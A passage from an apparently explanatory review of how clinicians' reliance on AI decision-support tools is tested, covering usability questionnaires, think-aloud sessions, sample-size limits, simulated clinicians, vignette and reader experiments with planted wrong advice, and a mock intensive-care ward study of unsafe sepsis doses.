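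These results have limits. The doctors belonged to a research group involved in the project, and the nurses never saw the if-then rules because the doctors had objected to them so strongly. The researchers also used invented data and a design that wasn't tied to any particular algorithm. Testing this early is useful for finding bad labels, but it couldn't show whether clinicians would rely too much on real recommendations.

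### What the questionnaires measure

Many teams end a session with the System Usability Scale (SUS), ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. To score it, the researcher subtracts 1 from each odd answer, subtracts each even answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5. Scores run from 0 to 100, and someone who picks the middle answer every time scores 50.

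One widely used benchmark counts scores above 72 as acceptable and above 85 as excellent. *CardioAI* reports an average of 72.33 for an AI display of heart risks from cancer treatment. *Machine Learning Prediction of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* reports 73.75 for an infection-risk tool and calls this good usability, but only two doctors filled in the form. Their scores were 70 and 77.5, three steps apart on the answer scale, and the tool would have fallen short of acceptable if both had given it 70.

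NASA-TLX measures workload by having users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), average workload with AI assistance fell from 44.4 to 38.4 out of 100 among nine senior clinicians and from 51.5 to 45.7 among seven junior ones. The two reductions were almost the same size, although the paper describes the juniors' as particularly pronounced. Only the juniors' reduction was statistically significant.

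Neither scale measures whether the user made a good decision. A doctor who approved every recommended dose without reading it would find the tool easy and the workload light. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants used three AI interfaces for sepsis in different ways, but their usability ratings did not differ significantly.

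### Intensive care clinicians and a sepsis model

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, ran a think-aloud study of a sepsis treatment display. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients in a clinical database and renamed it "Sepsis-AI" because some participants might have known about the debate over the original. The participants were 15 senior intensive care doctors, six advanced practice providers (staff such as nurse practitioners who also make treatment decisions) and three doctors in specialist training. Each spent 20 to 50 minutes on a video call and decided on treatment for four real patients from the database.

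The clinician made the first decision without AI, the second with a recommendation in plain text, the third with an added chart of the measurements that had most influenced the model's assessment of the patient, and the fourth with a ranking of five possible treatments. For fluid and vasopressors separately, the clinician chose to start or increase, to stop or decrease, or to change nothing. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had historically done.

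Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten matches versus eight. That is too few decisions to establish much, and the authors don't claim otherwise.

The recordings show more. From what the clinicians said while deciding, the researchers found four patterns:

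| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour across three decisions each with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The AI changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts of the advice and left others; 18 of 36 decisions showed no influence |
| Consider | 3 | They took the advice whole or not at all, and followed it in 3 of 9 decisions |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

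In total, the AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. Negotiation was the most common pattern, and a log of accepted and dismissed recommendations would not capture it well. One doctor did not object to a small dose of noradrenaline but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A hospital computer would probably count that as an override, even though the doctor might have given the drug by the afternoon.

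Thinking aloud also exposed a fault in the model. Its developers had sorted past fluid doses into five levels of roughly equal frequency, and because patients received little fluid in most four-hour periods, the levels were very low. One participant compared a recommended 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven of the 24 participants wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the legs to see whether fluid would help, but the AI had no access to the findings of such an examination.

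Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when an explanatory chart of influential measurements accompanied the text, but they followed its advice about as often. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so the higher rating may only reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

The study can't show which of the four patterns is best because no one knows the correct treatment for these patients. The seven who ignored the AI may have been right to. The researchers also chose cases of disagreement, so the 42% isn't an estimate of how often clinicians would follow the tool on a ward.

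### Swedish doctors and a melanoma detector

*Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* tests an AI skin microscope that reports either that melanoma can't be excluded or that there are no signs of it. In earlier tests on stored images, the AI detected 90% of melanomas and correctly identified 65% of harmless lesions. In the near-live test, fifteen doctors took a history, examined the skin and decided when to use the device. They thought aloud while using it and were then interviewed for 37 minutes on average. The researchers sorted the comments into 75 codes and then into three themes: trust, usability and clinical context.

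The doctors rated the tool highly, with an average SUS score of 84.8 and no score below 72.5. During the sessions, though, the phone turned in its handle while doctors adjusted the focus, and pinching the screen to enlarge the picture zoomed the whole browser page.

The tool's ease of use did not show whether doctors would follow its advice. One doctor expected to find it hard to leave a suspicious-looking lesion alone even if the phone classified it as benign. Another asked who would be responsible if the tool missed a melanoma. Such comments are weaker evidence of how doctors would act than their actual behaviour.

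The researchers also ran a separate image test with 25 doctors, who judged nine images without the AI and nine different ones with it. The share of melanomas they would remove or refer rose from 55% to 91%, and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared rose from 42% to 48%. Each set contained only two melanomas, so the first increase would overstate the AI's effect if the second pair was easier to recognise. Even with the AI, doctors failed to clear about half of the harmless lesions, which fits the comment about suspicious-looking lesions, though the AI may have wrongly flagged some of them too.

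### Where 5 users and 15 users come from

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. One user misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* users all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that a test with *n* users reveals the problem is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In 1992 Robert Virzi reported that four or five users found about 80% of a product's usability problems. A year later Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer fitted the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to a set of software projects, where *p* is the share of problems one user finds and *n* is the number of users. Nielsen later popularised their average value for *p*, 31%, which gives 84% for five users, and the rule that five users are enough spread from there. Morgan and colleagues, for instance, aimed for five participants from each of five professional fields.

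The FDA's 2016 guidance sets a minimum of 15 people per user group for validation, a number that comes largely from a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, whose figures the guidance cites. Faulkner had 60 people use a web-based program for recording working hours, then drew random groups from the 60 to see how many of the known problems each group would have found. Groups of five found 85% on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

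Both rules work well for common problems and badly for rare ones:

| Share of users affected | Chance that 5 users reveal it | Chance that 15 users reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |

A team needs 36 users to have an 84% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in twenty. The 31% figure isn't constant either. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), five human experts together found 57% of the issues in one app and 63% in another. If each expert had the same chance of spotting each issue, that chance was about 16% to 18%.

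The formula has a worse weakness for AI displays, because over-reliance can only appear when the advice is wrong. If the AI gives good advice throughout the session, *p* is zero for this problem, and adding users will not reveal it. To test whether doctors catch a dangerous dose, a team has to include one in the AI's advice.

Even then, a small test measures the rate poorly. Suppose 15 doctors each face a dangerous dose and all of them reject it. If the true rate of acceptance were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance of 15 rejections in a row, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. The usual 95% upper bound is therefore

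1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

Even if no doctor in the test accepts the dose, the true acceptance rate could be nearly one in five. To bring the upper bound on that rate below 5%, the company would need to test 59 doctors without an error, and to bring it below 1%, 299 doctors. If one of five doctors accepts the dose, the plausible range for the true rate is from below 1% to 72%.

Small tests are still useful. A team that watches two people misread the same unit should change the screen, even without knowing whether 10% or 40% of doctors would misread it. The small sample becomes a problem only when someone treats a session without errors as evidence that clinicians can safely rely on the tool. Test sessions are also calmer than the formula assumes, because a doctor on a video call with one patient and an unhurried researcher has no other alarms to deal with.

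### Whether talking changes the decision

If narrating their thoughts makes doctors more careful, think-aloud sessions will make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 psychology studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that people who simply said what they were thinking performed about as well as people who worked in silence, though they took longer. People who had to explain or justify their thinking did better than those who worked in silence.

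Clinical studies easily slip from asking participants to think out loud to asking them to explain their reasoning. The script in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, for a study of doctors using a sepsis AI, asks participants to think out loud and also to "explain to me how you are reasoning". A doctor who has to explain why a dose makes sense has more reason to check it. The script also describes the AI as "generally accurate, though of course it can make mistakes", which gives doctors an impression of its reliability before the first case. Some introduction is unavoidable, since hospitals introduce new tools too, but different wording might change how much doctors trust the AI.

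Silence is also hard to interpret. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the clinicians who ignored the AI said nothing about its recommendation in three of their 21 decisions. They may have read and rejected it, or barely looked at it. Researchers can sometimes find out which by recording the screen and asking afterwards, although Morgan and colleagues cite research in which comments made during a task revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than comments made afterwards.

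The little extra care doctors take when thinking aloud probably does no harm if the test is meant to find faults in a screen. But it lowers the measured rate at which they accept wrong advice, so a team that needs that rate should have the doctors work silently.

### AI models as simulated clinicians

Clinicians' time is expensive, and several groups have proposed using software in their place for early tests. In these proposals, an AI either inspects a screen as an interface specialist would or simulates the clinician.

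The evidence for using a language model as the inspector is decent. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* reports that one found 73% and 77% of the issues in the two apps, well ahead of the five experts combined, though neither app was a clinical tool. The 26 suggestions for the radiotherapy program came from ChatGPT, which had been given the manuals and ten still frames from each training video. It rated the same four kinds of fault as major on all six of the program's dashboards. The developers rated nothing above minor, but they thought nine suggestions worth acting on, and Court and colleagues report that the discussion led to seven entries in the program's log of possible changes. That is a good result for a test that takes so few resources. An AI agent that could click through the program might do better.

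The evidence for using simulated clinicians is much weaker. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a dashboard for diagnosing depression and post-traumatic stress, and had simulated psychologists make 480,000 decisions on it using 276 recorded interviews. Adding a confirmation step raised their acceptance of the AI's suggestion by 23 percentage points.

These simulated psychologists follow a short set of rules and don't use a language model. For each case, the program sets probabilities for accepting the suggestion, raising the severity or lowering it, and picks one at random. When the confirmation step is on, the program changes any override whose probability falls below a threshold into an acceptance, so acceptance could only go up. The 23-point increase measures the effect of the authors' rule, and a real psychologist might react to an extra click quite differently.

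Nearly all the simulated decisions took less than 139 milliseconds, and the study concludes that the confirmation step hardly slows the work. But that is shorter than a human reaction time, so the figure reflects the software's speed, not a clinician's. The study also counts acceptance of a suggestion as a gain, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

The simulation operates the real dashboard through a browser, so it is good at finding software faults such as a button that doesn't work or a decision missing from the log. It helps to find these before a psychologist uses the dashboard.

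Language models make more lifelike stand-ins for users, but the evidence on how closely they resemble real ones isn't encouraging. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) repeated twelve real studies of where people click first on a page, using models as the participants. The models clicked in misleading places because they matched words in ways that people don't, and they were too positive about what they saw. Giving them a detailed personality made only a superficial difference. In *UXAgent* (2025), five usability researchers looked at data from 60 AI agents using a shopping website. They found the agents unlike real humans but very helpful for improving the study plan, and the paper recommends using agents in pilots before testing with people.

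Simulated users may also be too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026), on simulated psychiatric patients, cites earlier findings that language models answering surveys vary less than real respondents and match individuals worse than they match group averages. In tests of how much clinicians rely on an AI, this lack of variation could matter more than any error in the average. Sivaraman and colleagues found seven clinicians who ignored the AI and two who accepted something from it every time. A hospital would want to know about those two, but a test would miss them if its simulated doctors all weighed the AI's advice sensibly.

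The right check would give real and simulated clinicians the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and compare what they do. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, with 137 simulated physicians answering a survey that real physicians had already taken. But the survey asked which preventive services they would put first in a short visit, not how they would respond to AI advice.

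Cenacchi and colleagues want researchers to label such results as simulated, run a small pilot with real clinicians, and adjust the simulated clinicians to match. This is sensible, but the pilot would have the same small-sample problem. If a pilot with five psychologists leaves the true acceptance rate anywhere between a few percent and 70%, another 480,000 simulated decisions will only reproduce the pilot's result.

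## Controlled experiments with written cases and images

A vignette experiment tests dozens or hundreds of clinicians on cases where the researchers know which advice is wrong. Unlike a small usability session, it can therefore estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice, at least for the cases it includes. No patient is treated based on the answers, so researchers can include errors that would be unethical to introduce on a ward.

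### How the experiments are built

Researchers write the cases or adapt them from real patients' records, and specialists settle the right answers. The advice comes from a real model or from the researchers themselves. A complete experiment would compare five conditions:

- no advice
- right advice
- right advice with an explanation
- wrong advice
- wrong advice with an explanation

Researchers randomly assign which condition each participant sees on each case. Doctors who see wrong advice should then be as skilled, on average, as those who see right advice, and their cases as difficult, so a large difference in their decisions can be attributed to the advice. Few experiments include all five conditions, which limits their conclusions. Without a no-advice condition, for example, an experiment can show that doctors make worse decisions with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that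 they make worse decisions than they would with no advice.

In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students each diagnosed nine patients. Three randomly assigned cases came with correct AI findings, three with incorrect ones and three with none. The incorrect findings were plausible abnormalities that the X-ray did not show. Students gave a provisional diagnosis from the written description, then a final one after seeing the X-ray and any findings. Because each student went through every condition, the researchers could compare the same student's results across conditions and needed fewer students. The drawback is that a student who catches one mistake may distrust the advice in later cases.

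*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used an AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites its sources. In only 48 of the 736 decisions was the doctor right at first and the AI wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions (35%), and the plausible range for the true rate is about 22% to 49%.

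### Reader studies

In a typical reader study, each radiologist reads the same set of stored images once with the AI and once without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Half of the readers start with the AI and half without it. The researchers know from biopsies or later scans which patients had the disease, so they can count how many cases each reader caught and how many healthy people they wrongly flagged.

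The result depends on two samples, the readers and the images. Suppose the benefit of the AI varies between readers with variance *r*², between images with variance *c*², and that *e*² is the remaining noise. With *R* readers and *N* images, the variance of the estimated benefit is about

*r*²/*R* + *c*²/*N* + *e*²/(*R* × *N*).

If only five radiologists take part, the first term stays at *r*²/5 however many images they read. The same formula applies to written cases, where the second term is usually the problem. An experiment that gives hundreds of doctors three wrong pieces of advice provides a lot of evidence about those three cases but much less about wrong advice in general.

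The FDA draft on AI reasonably treats reader studies as the typical evidence for imaging tools. Reading images on a screen is the radiologist's job, so a reader study leaves out less of the work than a written sepsis case does. Each reading can be scored as right or wrong, and many radiologists can read the same image without involving the patient again.

Reader studies also make it practical to study rare diseases. Roughly five in 1,000 screening mammograms show a cancer, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one cancer. Researchers therefore add many more images with cancer. This makes the reading less like real screening, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare (the prevalence effect). Reader studies are therefore more useful for comparing readers' performance with and without the AI than for predicting how many cancers they will find in practice.

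### How far advice moves a decision

In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), the first four of the sixteen cases were practice. The researchers drew the other twelve from a pool of 24 patients and arranged them so that different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions. They could then compare the doses for the same patient with and without the AI's recommendation.

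Besides the 90 ml/h shift in fluid, the AI's recommendation shifted vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average. Showing what other doctors had prescribed shifted fluid by 70 ml/h and vasopressor by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and neither change was statistically significant. These results don't establish that doctors find an AI more persuasive than their peers, because the peer doses differed in size from the AI's and appeared as a chart of the whole range, whereas the AI gave one number.

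The measure of influence is also rather blunt. It counts a change in either direction as a positive shift, so two groups of doctors who both saw no advice would still show a small influence by chance. It also can't show whether the advice led to better prescriptions. Some of the influence may be unwelcome to a hospital that wants its doctors to treat similar patients alike, because prescriptions spread further apart when the recommended dose was higher than doctors usually gave, although they moved closer together when it was lower.

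In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions that the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

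Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions did about four times as much harm as standard predictions did good. If *b* is the share of predictions that are biased, the average change without explanations is

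2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*,

which reaches zero when *b* is about 20%. Clinicians would do better without a tool that was biased in more than a fifth of cases, assuming they treat occasional errors as they treated frequent ones here.

### Doctors using language models

When a language model is available, doctors often choose whether to consult it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources. The doctors given the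 model therefore seem to have under-relied on it, though some may not have known how to get a good answer out of it.

A trial from summer 2025 found the opposite problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

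Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so 20 hours of training wasn't enough to prevent a gap. If those scores cover all six cases, the difference on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large, since both groups had sound advice on the rest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

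Wrong advice, whether planted by researchers or produced by the model itself, doesn't always leave doctors worse off than no advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested a purpose-built model, not a chatbot, and focused on difficult patients, for whom the model often gave poor advice. The 228 US critical care doctors chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for each patient. Because there was no known right answer, five experienced specialists rated every option from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful) without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted the top-rated options as optimal. Each doctor got one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which came with none.

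| Advice | Optimal choices by doctors | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. But doctors who saw one recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid, and their decisions were far better than the recommendations themselves. They chose exactly the recommended plan 27% of the time, against 8% for doctors without AI, and they moved towards poor recommendations about as much as towards good ones. They seem to have done better than the recommendations because, when one was poor, many who didn't follow it exactly chose a plan one step away, for example by accepting the fluid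 and changing the vasopressor, and these plans were often optimal.

The researchers suggest that an unexpected recommendation made doctors reconsider the patient. The direct evidence for this is thin. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, though five of them were in the group with a single recommendation. One said it "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

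Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but reliance on wrong advice still matters for safety. In one experiment, some doctors copied poor recommendations outright even though the average result looked harmless.

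### Explanations

Most of the experiments provide little evidence that explanations help doctors notice when the AI is wrong, although regulators and designers often hope they will. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could be zero.

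In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group on which the AI had based its dose. Doctors shifted their fluid prescriptions by 85 ml/h when they saw this explanation, compared with 90 ml/h when they saw only the AI's dose. Several commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

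*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result with images. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the further gain from the map was not statistically significant.

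The best evidence for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in a different format: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

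| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the top one | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% for the top one |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

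The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning format still did better. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning format's advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where the AI made the most difference. The format probably helped somewhat, but by less than 12 points.

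Radiologists shown the ranked list followed its top entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong. This result is more worrying because doctors learn to think in lists of possible diagnoses, so a list might be expected to keep them open-minded.

Citations are a kind of explanation, and they can make both right and wrong advice more convincing. Doctors who used CORA marked whether each cited source supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

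Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, however. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably, in which case the change of mind led to the rating, not the reverse. An experiment that randomly attached supportive-looking citations to wrong answers would show whether such citations change doctors' minds.

### Experience helps in some tasks

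*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram reader study by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

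| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong, and it also reports that experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often.

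Experts also have less to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the results of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Trainees, who have the most to gain from such a tool, are probably also the most easily misled by it.

In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, years of experience had almost no relation to how closely doctors followed the AI. The difference from radiologists may lie in the task. An experienced radiologist can see that a mammogram doesn't match the suggested rating, but an experienced intensive care doctor has no equivalent way to check an unusual fluid dose. If that explanation is right, hospitals can't assume that senior doctors will catch a dosing display's mistakes just because senior radiologists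 catch more of a detector's mistakes than junior ones do.

### How an on-screen test differs from a ward

Experiments include far more errors than a hospital would accept from a working tool. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI predictions were biased, and the Pakistani trial planted errors in half of the recommendations shown to one group. Clinicians who notice so many errors may become wary, and the experiment will then underestimate how readily they would follow a tool that seldom fails. Dratsch and colleagues tried to counter this by starting with ten correct suggestions, but clinicians can build trust in a hospital tool over months.

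The difficulty of the cases where the AI makes errors matters as much as the number of errors. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case, but a real model tends to fail on hard ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, for example, the model's recommendations for 6,928 patients had a higher estimated value overall than the original doctors' choices, but not for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Doctors struggle with such patients too, so an experiment that spreads errors evenly over easy and hard cases will make doctors look better at catching them than they would be in practice.

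Doctors who agree with a wrong AI would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised test in which the AI listened to a mock consultation and made suggestions during it. In the cases where the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who used it reached the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reporting only the 56.9% would have attributed to the AI many mistakes that doctors make anyway.

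Asking for a first opinion, as Lyell and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues did, solves that problem but can change the behaviour the experiment measures. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about experiments with doctors and laypeople, reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. A sepsis display that shows the dose as soon as the doctor opens the page also puts the suggestion first, so an experiment that asks doctors for their own judgement first will probably underestimate how often they follow such a display.

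Participants also work without interruptions, and often without much hurry. The Pakistani doctors had over 12 minutes per case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is one of the few experiments to add time pressure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, mainly to decide whether it was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 estimates with AI support, about 7%, they gave up a right answer because the AI was wrong, and in 29 they corrected a wrong answer. Time pressure left the 7% almost unchanged but made the errors larger. This is a reason to measure how far off a decision is, especially for doses. A deadline on a single task is still much milder than a ward round with alarms and phone calls.

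A written case also gives doctors less information to check the AI's advice against. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, whose experiments offered only a yes-or-no choice about treatment, points out that clinicians normally know the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. The participants didn't know whether the AI had been tested, and the paper suggests they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. Both the missing information and this assumption could make doctors follow the AI more than they would at the bedside.

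The lack of consequences could have the same effect. Lyell and colleagues told their students to treat each case as a real patient, but a careless answer couldn't hurt anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* tested people on matching faces, not on medicine. Wrong AI predictions sharply reduced their accuracy, and the paper suggests that people may agree with an AI more readily when their mistakes have no consequences. A doctor with a patient in septic shock has much more reason to check the dose, but may have less time to do so because other patients are waiting.

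## Simulated wards with mannequins and eye-tracking

High-fidelity simulation restores some of what a written case leaves out. The doctor can listen to a chest, question a nurse and watch a monitor with working alarms. But doctors have to attend in person, alone or in small teams, so these studies are usually much smaller than on-screen experiments.

### Inside the Imperial mock ward

For the sepsis study, Festor and colleagues recruited 38 doctors who were working in adult intensive care or had done so in the previous six months. Before the first patient, the researchers told them that the AI had passed several tests on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively, meaning on new patients as they came in. Each visit to a patient then followed the same steps:

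1. The doctor read a handover note and a paper chart, checked the monitor and examined the mannequin.
2. A researcher playing the nurse asked for doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The doctor also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A large screen beside the bed showed the AI's doses with explanations. The doctor rated their agreement on a five-point scale and answered the questions about dose, confidence and help again.
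4. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The question in step 4 distinguishes disagreement with a recommendation from concern that it is unsafe. A doctor may prefer 100 ml/h of fluid to the recommended 70 without thinking that 70 would harm the patient.

Each doctor saw four patients with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, for a total of 228 visits, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The paper's preprint, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), lists the doses the researchers chose. Each cell below gives fluid in ml/h, then noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

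| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia, two hours after admission | 900; 0 | 40; 0 |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection | 70; 0.09 | 5; 0.75 |
| Woman of 42, eight days after admission with COVID-19 | 50; 0.04 | 100; 0.54 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated colon | 236; 0.38 | 20; 0 |
| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | 30; 0.02 | 278; 0.47 |
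| Man of 29 with a suspected flesh-eating infection | 0; 0.19 | 377; 0.02 |

These are large errors. The 63-year-old man's dose was already 0.34 and rising when the AI recommended stopping the drug, and the unsafe noradrenaline dose for the 33-year-old woman was more than 20 times the safe one.

### What the doctors stopped

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who would have let the dose run but had asked for a senior opinion.

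Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let about 13 through, but in about seven of those 13 cases they had asked a senior colleague for help. The 92% figure counts all seven as caught, which assumes that the colleague would reject the dose. This is mostly reasonable, since the figure would only fall to about 91% if the colleague caught unsafe doses as often as the senior doctors in the study did.

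The doctors wanted a senior's help in 40% of visits before they had seen any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Although unsafe advice prompted more requests, the doctors who let an unsafe dose through asked about as often (seven of 13) as those who stopped one. This suggests that many requests came from general uncertainty about the patient and not from suspicion of the dose. A senior called for that reason might not question the recommended dose.

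Seniority changed how doctors protected the patient more than how often they did.

| | Under 5 years in intensive care | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe dose | 79% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% | 28% |
| Stopped the unsafe dose or asked for help | 94% | 91% |

The two figures in the top row can't average to the overall 83%, so one of them is probably slightly wrong. Only the difference in requests for help was statistically significant. Junior doctors reached 94% largely by asking for help, so their figure depends on having someone to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only when they have access to senior advice.

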